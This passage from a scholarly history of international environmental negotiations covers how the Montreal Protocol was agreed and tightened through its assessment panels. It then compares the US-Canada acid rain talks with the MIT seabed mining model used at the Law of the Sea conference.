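In December 1986, the United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95%. The other main producers were far from ready to accept this. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986) describes differences that the first round had narrowed but not resolved. After the February round, the chairman, Winfried Lang of Austria, had a draft that left the size of the cut open, between 10 and 50%. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987), the European Community's opening offer was 20%.

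In Geneva, Tolba called for a phase-out by 2000. He then met privately with the heads of a few delegations, none of them from a developing country, and produced a compromise: a freeze, a 20% cut, and a possible further 30% cut. Nobody formally accepted it, according to *Ozone Protection Negotiations* (Negroponte 1987), a memo from the State Department's environment bureau. Canada and the Nordic countries thought it might be too weak, and the Community, Japan and the Soviet Union thought it might be too strong.

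Much of the remaining argument was about whether the further 30% cut would need a majority vote to confirm it or would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it. The second rule gave chemical companies more reason to invest in substitutes, since a few undecided governments could not block the cut.

The US government was divided. *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987) reports that the Interior Department and the White House science office opposed any cut beyond 20%. The Senate, however, had voted 80 to 2 for an automatic cut of at least 50%. On 25 June, the White House (1987) instructed its delegation to seek both cuts, each automatic unless two-thirds of the parties voted to reverse it. By August, *Protocol expected to help save ozone*, a New Zealand newspaper article, reported that the draft protocol would halve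 production in steps over eight years.

On 16 September, governments in Montreal agreed to freeze five CFCs from 1989 and cut them by 20% by 1994 and 50% by 1999. They agreed only to freeze halons, which had military uses. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got an extra ten years, and parties would ban imports of them from countries that did not join. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed immediately.

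The timetable for the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut reflected what industry could probably deliver, much like the 30% sulphur cut at Helsinki. The 50% figure did not come from a model. American officials had acknowledged in 1986 that nobody could determine a safe level of emissions, and the Würzburg models still showed ozone losses when developed countries halved their use. Secretary of State George Shultz explained the cut's two steps in a letter of June 1987, which Benedick's briefing includes. American industry could manage the first 20% with existing products. The other 30% would require new substitutes, which companies would have eight to twelve years to develop.

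### Four explanations of the agreement

Governments had rejected controls in March 1985. Explaining the protocol therefore means identifying what changed in the next two and a half years, and why governments agreed to a 50% cut instead of a freeze.

Haas (1992) argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that an "epistemic community" affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules. This was a network of scientists and officials in several countries who shared an understanding of the problem and pressed for regulation. The workshops and the Würzburg meeting fit this account, including in their timing. But many of the scientists had been making their case since the 1970s, and their presence had not been enough in 1985. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer according to Peter Haas* also lists Benedick and his superior, John Negroponte, as members. If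 the chief American negotiators belong to the community, its influence is hard to separate from that of the United States.

The political scientist Karen Litfin puts more weight on how people framed and interpreted uncertain knowledge, according to *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of her book on the India Environment Portal. The same Würzburg results could support a freeze, because the losses would be small, or deep cuts, because they would not be zero. In February, the American delegate had argued that engineers build safeguards into a bridge without first proving that it will collapse. West Germany argued in April that proof of harm to health would probably come too late. The discovery of the ozone hole after the Vienna Convention may explain why such arguments became more persuasive. Litfin's account is less useful for explaining the exact size of the cut, and it is hard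 to say what evidence could refute it.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) emphasise the interests of DuPont, the largest CFC producer. CFCs were becoming less profitable, the company had identified promising alternatives, and an international limit would create a market for them. The main American industry group dropped its opposition to all controls in September 1986, before the talks resumed and seven months before Würzburg, so the models' agreement cannot have caused that change. However, the group accepted only a limit on future growth, far less than a 50% cut. In March 1988, DuPont refused to stop making CFCs. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, it reversed itself three weeks later, the same month that a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. Business interests help to explain why resistance weakened, but DuPont does not seem to have planned the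 phase-out all along.

In his papers, Benedick presents the agreement largely as an American achievement, but he wrote them while defending his negotiating position against rival departments. The United States did propose the basic structure of a freeze followed by scheduled cuts, and it lobbied other governments through its embassies. But Tolba's group had drafted the 20% and 30% steps about eight weeks before the White House endorsed them, so the United States was accepting a compromise as well as leading others toward one.

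Pielke and Betsill trace American leadership to a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which required the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger public health. An environmental group sued the agency in 1984 for failing to act, and the settlement set deadlines for a decision in 1987. American companies might therefore face strict rules that their foreign competitors did not, which gave both the companies and the government a reason to want a treaty. The 1977 law also made the wide range of model estimates less of an obstacle, because the EPA had to show only that harm was reasonable to expect, not how large it would be.

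## The ozone assessment panels and the tightening of controls after 1987

The governments that agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use expected to revise that figure. Article 6 of the protocol required the parties (the states that had joined) to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, "on the basis of available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". They had to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels had a year to report.

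### Who sits on the panels

At their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989, the parties set up four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The last two soon merged into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, or technology panel. Under the terms of reference in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, the experts would review existing knowledge, and a working group of the parties would combine the four reports and draft recommendations. The parties were supposed to receive the combined report at least eight months before they met to decide.

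The scientific panel's co-chairs plan each assessment and who will write it with the help of an international steering group. Several reviewers comment on each chapter by mail, and participants in a week-long review meeting then settle the conclusions and the executive summary. UNEP counted 304 researchers from 35 countries in the 1998 assessment. Governments do not approve the wording, whereas at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change government delegates approve the main summary line by line.

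Governments have more control over who sits on the technology panel. The Ozone Secretariat's *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* sets out the current rules, which date from 2012. Individual governments nominate the panel's 18 to 22 members, and the annual meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. About half should come from developing countries. Under the earlier rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, the panel could put forward candidates itself after consulting their governments. Now it can only suggest names, and the candidate's government must agree.

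Members act as individuals and take no instructions from the governments that nominated them. Committees of about 20 experts do most of the detailed work, and each committee covers a group of uses such as refrigeration or fire suppression. The committees write their reports by consensus and must include minority views. The panel can comment on a committee's final report but must pass it to governments unchanged, apart from corrections. Outsiders can submit information but can't observe meetings or read drafts.

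The panel "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", though it may make technical recommendations if governments ask for them. So it can report that factories could stop using a chemical by 1997, but not that governments should ban it by then. In practice, such a report puts pressure on any government that wants to wait until 2005, because that government has to explain why its factories need longer.

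### Why the technology panel includes industry experts

The people who make circuit boards are best placed to judge whether a new solvent cleans them well enough. Companies also know which substitutes they are testing and how soon they could produce them. The technology panel has therefore always included experts from industry as well as from governments and universities. This meant that the ozone negotiators got their estimates of feasibility partly from the people who would have to make the change, whereas the economic data in RAINS came from IIASA's calculations, which governments then checked.

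The industry experts on the technology panels often had a financial interest in the panels' conclusions. A company that sells a substitute gains from an early ban, while one that still depends on the old chemical gains from delay. If both are on the panel, each has a reason to challenge the other's claims. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the technology assessments were central to the rapid tightening of the controls, because they got industry experts to solve problems together and gave them useful knowledge in return. This arrangement depends on some members having a commercial reason to want the chemical gone, and a panel on a product with no profitable substitute may lack such members.

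The earlier rules required members to annually disclose any business or financial interest in ozone-depleting chemicals or their alternatives, as well as any company funding for their work on the panel. The current code of conduct also forbids them to represent outside interests before the panel, and the panel can remove a member by a two-thirds vote. Disclosure lets governments take a member's interests into account, but the member still takes part in the discussion. Because the drafts are confidential, outsiders can't easily check whether those interests affected the result.

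The work is also unpaid. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *47th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2025) reports that more than 150 volunteers served on the panel and its committees. Several governments said recruitment was getting harder and more experts from developed countries were struggling to fund their participation. Kenya was concerned about how few members came from Africa. Experts can take part more easily if their employers pay for their time and travel, which probably favours large companies and well-funded agencies.

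### Chlorine loading

The models compared in Würzburg in 1987 had agreed far better about how much chlorine would build up than about how much ozone the atmosphere would lose. Chlorine was therefore the better basis for comparing control schedules. Chlorine loading is the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere, with bromine converted to an equivalent amount of chlorine:

chlorine loading = n₁C₁ + n₂C₂ + … + α(m₁B₁ + m₂B₂ + …)

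Each C is the concentration of a gas that contains chlorine, and n is the number of chlorine atoms in each molecule of that gas. B and m are the corresponding values for gases that contain bromine, and α is the number of chlorine atoms that do as much damage as one bromine atom. CFC-11 has three chlorine atoms, so 100 parts per trillion of it adds 300 parts per trillion of chlorine.

To project the loading, scientists need to know how long each gas survives. In simplified form, the amount of a gas in the air changes each year by

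E − A ÷ L

where E is the year's emissions, A is the amount already in the air, and L is the average lifetime of the gas in years.

Suppose the air holds 15 years' worth of current emissions of a gas with a 100-year lifetime. Natural processes remove a hundredth of that amount each year, or 15% of a year's emissions. The other 85% accumulates, so emissions must fall by 85% just to stop the build-up.

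A 50% cut, like the one agreed in Montreal, would leave emissions at more than three times the rate of removal. The amount in the air would keep rising towards 50 years' worth of current emissions, which is over three times the starting amount. If emissions stopped, about half the gas would still be there 69 years later. Delegates could do these calculations themselves, without trusting anyone's model of ozone chemistry.

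Concentrations of short-lived gases respond much faster to emission cuts. Methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent, lasts about five years, so natural processes remove about a fifth of it each year. If the air holds four years' worth of emissions, that removal equals about 80% of a year's emissions, and a 20% cut stops the build-up. This made methyl chloroform a good target despite its small share of weighted production. UNEP reports that total chlorine in the lower atmosphere was declining by 1998, largely because methyl chloroform was falling, while chlorine from CFCs was still rising slightly.

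A government could compare two proposed schedules by plotting the future chlorine loading under each, as UNEP did for successive versions of the protocol. The height of the curve indicates the ozone loss in a given year, while the area under it indicates long-term harm such as skin cancer. Negotiators also had a rough target of about 2 parts per billion, the chlorine loading when the ozone hole appeared around 1980, and could ask when each schedule would return the atmosphere to that level. They used this figure somewhat as acid rain negotiators used critical loads.

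### London and Copenhagen

In 1989, the panels reported that human-made chlorine and bromine had caused the Antarctic ozone hole and that polar clouds had made the loss worse. This settled the question of the hole's cause, which negotiators had set aside in 1987. Scientists had also detected a winter decline in ozone over the Northern Hemisphere, where most CFC producers were. The technology experts described ways to clean electronics without CFC-113 and to train firefighters without releasing halons.

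In London in June 1990, the parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, and methyl chloroform by 2005. They also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying.

The panels probably did not determine the 2000 deadline for ending CFC production. The European Community and the United States both backed that date in March 1989, and the parties endorsed it in a non-binding declaration in Helsinki that May. The panels' first reports came later that year. The case is stronger that the panels influenced which chemicals the treaty covered, because calculations of chlorine loading showed how much methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride mattered.

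At Copenhagen in November 1992, the treaty matched a panel's finding more closely. The technology panel had found substitutes in every sector that would allow CFC use to virtually end between 1995 and 1997. The parties moved the end of CFC production to 1996 and of halon production to 1994. Scientists had also measured ozone losses outside the tropics in spring and summer, when more people are outdoors, as well as in winter.

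However, the United States had already announced in February 1992 that it would stop by the end of 1995, and UNEP notes that many multinational companies were moving much faster than the protocol required. The panel was partly reporting what these companies had already decided to do. Its findings could still affect the negotiations, since a government whose manufacturers asked for more time could learn that their competitors didn't need it.

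| Meeting | End of CFC production in developed countries | Main chemicals added | Projected chlorine loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal 1987 | none (50% cut by 1999) | five CFCs, three halons | continued growth |
| London 1990 | 2000 | ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | much slower growth until about 2040, then possibly faster |
| Copenhagen 1992 | 1996 | HCFCs, methyl bromide | a peak, but a later rise still possible |
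| Vienna 1995 | 1996 | none | no return to growth if every country complies |

*The last column follows UNEP's description, except for the 1987 entry, which follows from the example above.*

Atmospheric chlorine would have kept rising even with the deep cuts agreed in London. The 1995 decisions mattered because they eventually limited production or consumption of every controlled chemical in every country. For CFCs and halons, developing countries got deadlines ten years later than those developed countries had accepted in London.

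### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can tighten the treaty in two ways. An amendment can add a new chemical, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and it takes effect six months after the official notice without ratification. A party can avoid an adjustment only by leaving the protocol. If the parties fail to reach consensus on an adjustment, the treaty allows them to adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, though they have never had to vote on one.

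In London the parties used both an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment sped up the CFC phase-out and took effect in March 1991. The amendment, which included the controls on methyl chloroform, entered into force in August 1992, and only for the parties that had ratified it. The 2012 amendment to the Gothenburg Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force.

Adjustments made the panels much more useful. When the technology panel found that industry could move faster, the parties could turn that finding into a schedule binding on every party within about a year, so they could accept a modest cut first and ask the panels later whether they could go further. If every new date had required ratification, some countries would have been on the 1987 schedule and others on the 1990 or 1992 one, and companies would have been less certain about when the market for CFCs would close.

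The parties can also adjust the ozone depletion potential listed in the treaty for a chemical, but they don't have to follow the scientific panel. The panel's estimate for methyl bromide fell from 0.6 in 1994 to 0.4 in 1998, while the treaty figure stayed at 0.6. Changing the treaty figure would have altered how much each party's past and future use counted.

### HCFCs in 2007 and HFCs in 2016

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, contain hydrogen, which makes much of the gas break down before it reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-22, which the 1987 negotiators listed as CFC-22, therefore has a low ozone depletion potential. Companies switched to HCFCs in the early 1990s, and in Copenhagen the parties classed them as transitional and agreed to phase them out in developed countries by 2030. Developing countries did not have to freeze their use of HCFCs until 2016 and could continue using them until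 2040.

By the mid-2000s, HCFC production in developing countries was growing quickly. This production also harmed the climate, partly because making HCFC-22 produces HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. Some factories earned carbon credits for destroying their HFC-23, which made HCFC-22 more profitable to produce. In August 2007, a task force of the technology panel reported on the benefits of ending HCFC use earlier. The parties adopted a faster phase-out schedule the following month.

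The parties made this change as an adjustment, so it applied to every party that had accepted controls on HCFCs. Developed countries had to cut their use by 75% by 2010, instead of the 65% required by the old schedule. Developing countries would freeze their use in 2013, cut it by 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025, and end it in 2030, except for an average of 2.5% of the baseline until 2040, mainly to service existing equipment. In July 2025, delegates were reviewing whether developing countries still needed this allowance.

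Many companies replaced HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. When the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year. The protocol did not yet cover HFCs, so controlling them required an amendment, which the parties had been negotiating for seven years. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the legal justification is that the Vienna Convention obliges parties to protect people and the environment from harmful effects, including changes in climate that affect the ozone layer.

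| Group | First limit takes effect | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 (a cut) | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 (a freeze) | 80% by 2045 |
| Other developing countries | 2028 (a freeze) | 85% by 2047 |

The parties weight each HFC in these schedules by its effect on the climate, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. They can't compare the schedules by chlorine loading, because HFCs add no chlorine. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the scientific panel estimated in its 2022 assessment that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

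Ten years after Kigali, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. The other 23 had no obligation to cut HFCs, whereas an adjustment would have covered every party.

### The methyl bromide exemptions

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997, the parties moved the deadline for ending its use in developed countries forward to 2005. They allowed exemptions for "critical uses" if a government could show that farmers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market. A committee of the technology panel reviewed each request and advised how many tonnes to approve.

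The United States requested an exemption for 2005, when its use was supposed to have ended, equal to about 39% of its 1991 baseline. The parties could not agree on the exemptions in Nairobi in November 2003, so they held their first extraordinary meeting in Montreal the following March. There they allowed the United States 35% of its baseline, with new production limited to 30% and the rest to come from existing stocks.

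The committee had a harder task than the experts on CFCs. Whether an alternative works depends on a farm's soil, pests and climate, and on which pesticides local regulators allow. Its economic feasibility depends on how much profit a farmer should be expected to give up. The committee used common assumptions about doses and about plastic films that hold the gas in the soil, and recommended smaller amounts when requests exceeded what these assumptions implied. Governments applying for exemptions could reply that the assumptions did not fit their farms, and these governments had most of the evidence.

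Commercial interests also differed, since large chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while strawberry growers expected only higher costs and competition from countries with more time to comply. The sociologist Brian Gareau argues in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that negotiators in these talks increasingly favored protecting particular economic interests over precaution. This fits the American case, although the farmers also faced real technical difficulties. The two explanations are hard to separate because profitability is itself one of the tests for an exemption.

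The parties responded partly by changing how the committee worked. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/3* lists a 2004 review of the committee's procedures and terms of reference, and financial assistance for it from the same year. The parties kept the exemptions but approved smaller amounts over the years. In 2025, for the first time, no government requested an exemption.

The treaty exempts methyl bromide used to treat traded goods against pests. Countries still use 7,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year for this purpose and release over 85% of it into the air. The committee also told delegates in July 2025 that recent papers had found a further 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes of annual emissions between 2011 and 2020 that reported consumption did not explain.

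### The CFC-11 emissions found in 2018

Every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11 by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but emissions from these sources should have been shrinking.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Scientists can calculate emissions of a gas by using the equation for chlorine loading in reverse if they know the gas's lifetime, its concentration and how quickly that concentration is changing. Montzka's team found that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

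Changes in air circulation could also have slowed the decline, so the team looked for other evidence. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had widened, which suggested a new source in the north. Other pollutants arriving with CFC-11 at the Hawaiian station suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

That July, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of additional emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. These emissions accounted for 40 to 60% of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest, because few monitoring stations are downwind of other industrial regions.

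In November 2018, the parties asked the scientific and technology panels to investigate. A task force of the technology panel concluded that leaks from old products were unlikely to explain the increase, and that someone had probably resumed production to supply foam makers. China increased its inspections and prosecuted some offenders. Montzka and colleagues later found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, which suggests enforcement worked. But Chinese inspectors had found far less illegal production than the measurements implied, so most of the producers remain unidentified.

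The protocol relies on governments' own figures to judge compliance, and in this case those figures were wrong for years. The panels' procedures missed the error, which scientists discovered by measuring the air independently. The panels then helped to rule out innocent explanations. The parties responded in 2021 by deciding to improve monitoring of the gases the treaty controls.

### The 2025 and 2026 meetings

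Five years later, the parties had still not agreed on how to run new monitoring stations. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they discussed stations in underrepresented regions, particularly in the Global South, in Kigali on 2–7 November 2026, but did not settle the arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. Existing monitoring was also under threat. IISD, which publishes Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reports that an American environmental group had warned in July 2025 of cuts at NOAA and NASA, and that several parties cautioned against relying on "just one country to do the heavy lifting". By September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization was warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

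Air measurements indicate higher HFC-23 emissions than governments report, as they did with CFC-11. The parties have adopted a decision on HFC-23 every year since 2022. In the latest, adopted in Kigali, they encouraged each other to share measured emissions data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. The CFC-11 discovery led to a sharp fall in emissions within about a year, but CFC-11 was already banned, and investigators soon traced much of the unreported emissions to two provinces. HFC-23 is a by-product of legal manufacturing, so a factory can release it without making anything illegal.

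The Kigali meeting also set the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027–2029. The technology panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. This was about 57% of the panel's lowest estimate. In 2023, the panel estimated a need of roughly $1 billion for the three years before 2027, and the parties agreed on almost exactly that amount. The parties evidently treat the panel's estimates as advice when money is short.

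Some governments also dispute the panels' judgement about the substitutes. Several HFC replacements break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water and is one of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. In July 2025, the EU objected to the environmental effects panel's rating of the risk as minimal, and Norway and Switzerland cited newer studies. The United States, Kuwait, and Trinidad and Tobago warned against politicising the science. The EU was considering limits on such chemicals at home, so it had a stake in the answer, as did countries that wanted to keep using the substitutes.

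Despite such disagreements, governments give the panels new work. Cuba proposed a study of unwanted refrigerants in July 2025, and the proposal became a formal decision that November. The parties also adopted a decision on halon-1301, for which aircraft makers still lack certified alternatives for some uses. In 2026, they reorganised the committee on medical and chemical uses and had some committees report and meet in person less often.

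All three panels had assessments due in 2026. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) announces that the scientific panel has published its executive summary and that the full report will follow at the end of the year. The assessment goes beyond the refrigerants and spray cans of 1987 to cover how injecting particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet might affect ozone.

The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was worse than the previous year's because of the weather, but NOAA (2026) says the long-term recovery is still on track. A more lasting concern is the treaty's exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The exemption assumes that very little escapes. According to new research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), rising feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade, into the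 2070s. In July 2025, the technology panel's experts told delegates that monitoring near individual plants could help fill the gaps in feedstock data.

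## Two comparison cases: the US-Canada acid rain talks and the seabed mining model

In the European acid rain talks and the ozone talks, governments shared some of the scientific work and reached agreement, so those cases can't show whether the agreement depended on the sharing. Two other negotiations from the same period help because each had only one of the two. The United States and Canada studied acid rain together but failed to agree on a treaty. Delegates to a United Nations conference agreed on what seabed miners should pay, with the help of a model that none of them had built.

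### The US-Canada work groups

In 1978, the US Congress made the first formal request for talks with Canada, partly because of a planned coal-fired power station in western Ontario, close to a wilderness area in Minnesota. But the Midwest's power stations and factories emitted so much sulphur dioxide that Canada soon had the stronger complaint. On 5 August 1980, the two governments signed a Memorandum of Intent to negotiate a treaty on air pollution crossing their border.

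The memorandum created work groups of scientists and officials from both countries to prepare for the talks. The groups had to report by January 1982 using existing information. Their reports covered the damage from acid rain, the sources of emissions and the cost of controlling them, the effect of emission cuts on deposition, and ways to divide the cuts. RAINS linked much the same steps in one calculation, but here separate groups reported on them.

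Courtney Riordan describes the work in *Acid Deposition*. Riordan was a US Environmental Protection Agency official who took part in the negotiations and co-wrote the report on damage. The groups agreed on how much each country emitted, what control equipment cost and could achieve, and how accurately regional models could predict the change in acid rain when a major source region cut its emissions. They also agreed on how little anyone knew about the effects on crops, forests and buildings.

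This was a substantial achievement for less than two years' work. It was also more of a joint effort than RAINS, which an outside institute had written for the European governments.

### The dispute over lakes

Scientists from both countries accepted that sulphur from the air had acidified some lakes, a few hundred in the United States and about 100 in Canada. They could not agree on how many other lakes were affected or on how much deposition lakes could tolerate.

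Researchers had mostly studied lakes in places with known problems, such as southern Ontario and the Adirondack mountains of New York. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from these lakes to all the others, because they considered the soils and geology similar across the region. The Americans refused because they believed that nearby smelters had helped acidify many of the lakes, and that soils varied enough within the region to change how a lake responded.

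Suppose researchers test 500 of a region's 20,000 lakes and find that 100 are acidic. If the 500 are typical, about 4,000 lakes in the region are acidic. But if the researchers chose those lakes because fish were dying there, and only 1% of the other lakes are acidic, the total is about 295. The researchers would need a representative sample to tell which estimate is right, because testing more lakes in the same places would not settle the question. Nobody had such a sample in 1982.

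The Canadians also wanted the group to conclude that limiting the sulphate in rain and snow to 20 kilograms per hectare a year would protect all but the most sensitive lakes. They had found acid lakes where deposition was above 25 to 35 kilograms, and none where it was below 20. The Americans replied that some lakes in Norway and Sweden seemed to have turned acid at only 10. Those lakes might have received more sulphur in dry form, or their surroundings might have been worse at neutralising acid. The Americans wanted to estimate how many lakes would be acid at each of several levels between 10 and 40 kilograms, and let politicians choose a level.

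The American objections were scientifically reasonable. The Canadian proposal also included a policy judgement, since a limit that protects "all but the most sensitive" lakes leaves the most sensitive ones unprotected. But the American alternative required even more knowledge. Filling in such a table required a formula relating deposition to the chemistry of lakes with different soils, and the Americans said that no adequate one existed. Their position therefore left the negotiators without a target or a set of options to choose from.

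### The change of government in Washington

Jimmy Carter's administration had signed the memorandum, but Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, a year before the reports were due. Riordan writes that the Canadian scientists had expected the two countries to sign an agreement on emission cuts around the start of 1982, while the United States saw the work groups differently. The process broke down during 1982.

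Congress was divided too. Members from New England, New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin wanted power stations to emit less, and they had some support from western states with low-sulphur coal to sell. Several Midwestern states had large emissions and large deposits of high-sulphur coal, and their members opposed new controls, as did Reagan. Opponents estimated that new controls would cost up to $4 billion a year for as long as 20 years. They first wanted more research and time to see what a 27% fall in emissions between 1974 and 1980 would achieve.

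One of their main arguments was that nobody could estimate how many lakes were acidic, which was also the American position in the work group. The politicians may have been following sound advice, or the government's scientists may have been influenced by what their government wanted. Riordan's account can't settle which, because Riordan represented one side. Riordan concludes that the less the public agrees on what to do, the more scientific certainty a decision requires. If so, a complete survey of the lakes might only have moved the argument to another gap in the evidence.

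### NAPAP

The United States already had a research programme for filling those gaps. Congress had authorised it in June 1980 for ten years, and it was later named the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). Its annual budget grew from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987. The 1987 budget was roughly 40 times what Europe's EMEP centres cost in 2004, though the centres did far less original research.

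Most of the growth came after the talks with Canada had failed. Supporters of emission controls accepted research instead of action, but on three conditions. Opponents had to explain why each uncertainty mattered for policy, the researchers had to show they could greatly reduce it within five to ten years, and the government had to provide the money.

As a result, NAPAP worked on the questions that had divided the work group. In 1984, it began a statistical survey of lakes and streams, which would supply the representative sample. Its researchers also ran three models on data from 145 watersheds to predict how lakes would respond to future deposition. They tested the models by adding acid to experimental plots. They had less success with sulphur that falls in dry form, because both the methods and the money were inadequate.

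The programme was weaker at helping politicians choose between policies. According to Pielke and Betsill, a task group was supposed to use the findings to compare policy options, with the first report due in 1985. A new director moved the programme towards natural science, and it disbanded the group and stopped funding integrated assessment models. The first report came out two years late, in 1987. Critics generally praised its scientific chapters but objected to its executive summary, which emphasised that current pollution would not cause abrupt damage. The reports planned for 1987 and 1989 never appeared.

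The final assessment came too late for the debate over the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. One congressional staff member called it "totally irrelevant" to the amendments. Pielke and Betsill think "irrelevant" is misleading because the research was useful for several policy questions, but they agree that it influenced the 1990 law only indirectly.

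Explanations of the failure differ. NAPAP's first director blamed the delay of the 1985 report and autocratic management afterwards. A former head of NOAA said the final report was late largely for political reasons, because it did not support every part of the Bush administration's plan. An oversight board found that NAPAP had spent less than 10% of its money on assessment. Congress therefore acted without the advice it had commissioned ten years earlier. In March 1991, after the law had passed, the United States and Canada signed an air quality agreement.

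### What the seabed model calculated

The seabed negotiations were about manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal that lie on the deep ocean floor and contain nickel, copper and cobalt as well as manganese. In 1970, the UN General Assembly had declared the seabed beyond national borders the common heritage of mankind. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, with more than 150 states, planned an International Seabed Authority that would license miners and collect payments from them. Developing countries wanted large payments, which industrial countries worried would stop anyone from mining. Nobody had run a commercial seabed mine, so neither side knew how much one would earn.

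A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, had built a computer model of such a mine. *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling, 1978) describes a typical case in which a company lifts three million tons of nodules a year from 18,000 feet of water and ships them 1,750 nautical miles to a processing plant. The user could change nearly 200 assumptions. If the user changed the water depth, for example, the model recalculated the pumping power, the pipe size and the cost of both.

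From the costs and revenues of each year, the model calculated the internal rate of return. This is the interest rate r at which the project's future earnings are worth exactly what the company spends on it:

F₀ + F₁/(1 + r) + F₂/(1 + r)² + … + Fₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ = 0

Each F is the money coming in minus the money going out in that year. A company will normally invest only if r is well above what it could earn with less risk.

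In the typical case, the company spent about $560 million before it sold any metal. It then earned $258 million a year, two thirds of it from nickel, and spent about $100 million a year on operations. The return was 18.14%. It fell by about nine percentage points if revenue was 25% lower, and to 12.95% if there was a two-year delay between investing and starting to mine. These results gave the delegates a scale for judging the proposed payments.

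The formula also shows that a miner's return depends on when it pays the Authority. Suppose a miner invests 100 and earns 25 a year for ten years, a return of about 21.4%. If it pays the Authority 5 every year, the return falls to about 15.1%. If it pays nothing for five years and then 10 a year for the next five, the return is about 17.6%, and the Authority still receives 50 in total. According to Lance Antrim, one of the model's builders, developing countries cared mainly about the total and industrial countries about the early years, so later payments could suit both.

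### How delegates came to trust it

Antrim tells the model's history in a chapter of *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (Nyhart 1985). The model began in a course run by MIT and Harvard Law School, as part of a graduate thesis on how regulation would affect mining companies. The students had no research budget, so they calculated by hand, and each run took more than a day. NOAA then paid MIT to expand the model and put it on a computer, so that the US government could use it to plan its own regulations.

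Americans built the model with American government money, and the American delegation was the first to use it at the conference, so developing countries had good reason to be suspicious. James Sebenius, an economist at the US Commerce Department, saw that they could use it to compare the payment proposals, and the delegation used it to test different royalties.

In late 1978, Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the negotiating group on payments, was trying to break the deadlock. Elliot Richardson, the head of the American delegation, recommended making the model available to everyone. The Neptune Group, an association of church organisations, hosted a Saturday workshop away from the UN so that attending would not look like accepting the model. The MIT team explained the model in detail and took questions from delegates and mining companies.

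Representatives of the European mining industry criticised the model. Antrim suspects this was partly because they disliked having an independent source of figures about their business. The criticism seems to have helped, because it and MIT's replies persuaded leading delegates from developing countries that the model would not be biased against them. Then Jens Evensen of Norway, whom developing countries respected, asked MIT to evaluate his own proposal and promised to use the results to revise it.

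The delegates also had ways to check the model. MIT had published a full report on its assumptions, and any delegation could ask to have a proposal tested. Over 75% of the cost estimates came from sources other than the four main mining consortia, although the consortia had reviewed earlier drafts. The builders based many costs on existing technology, such as offshore oil equipment.

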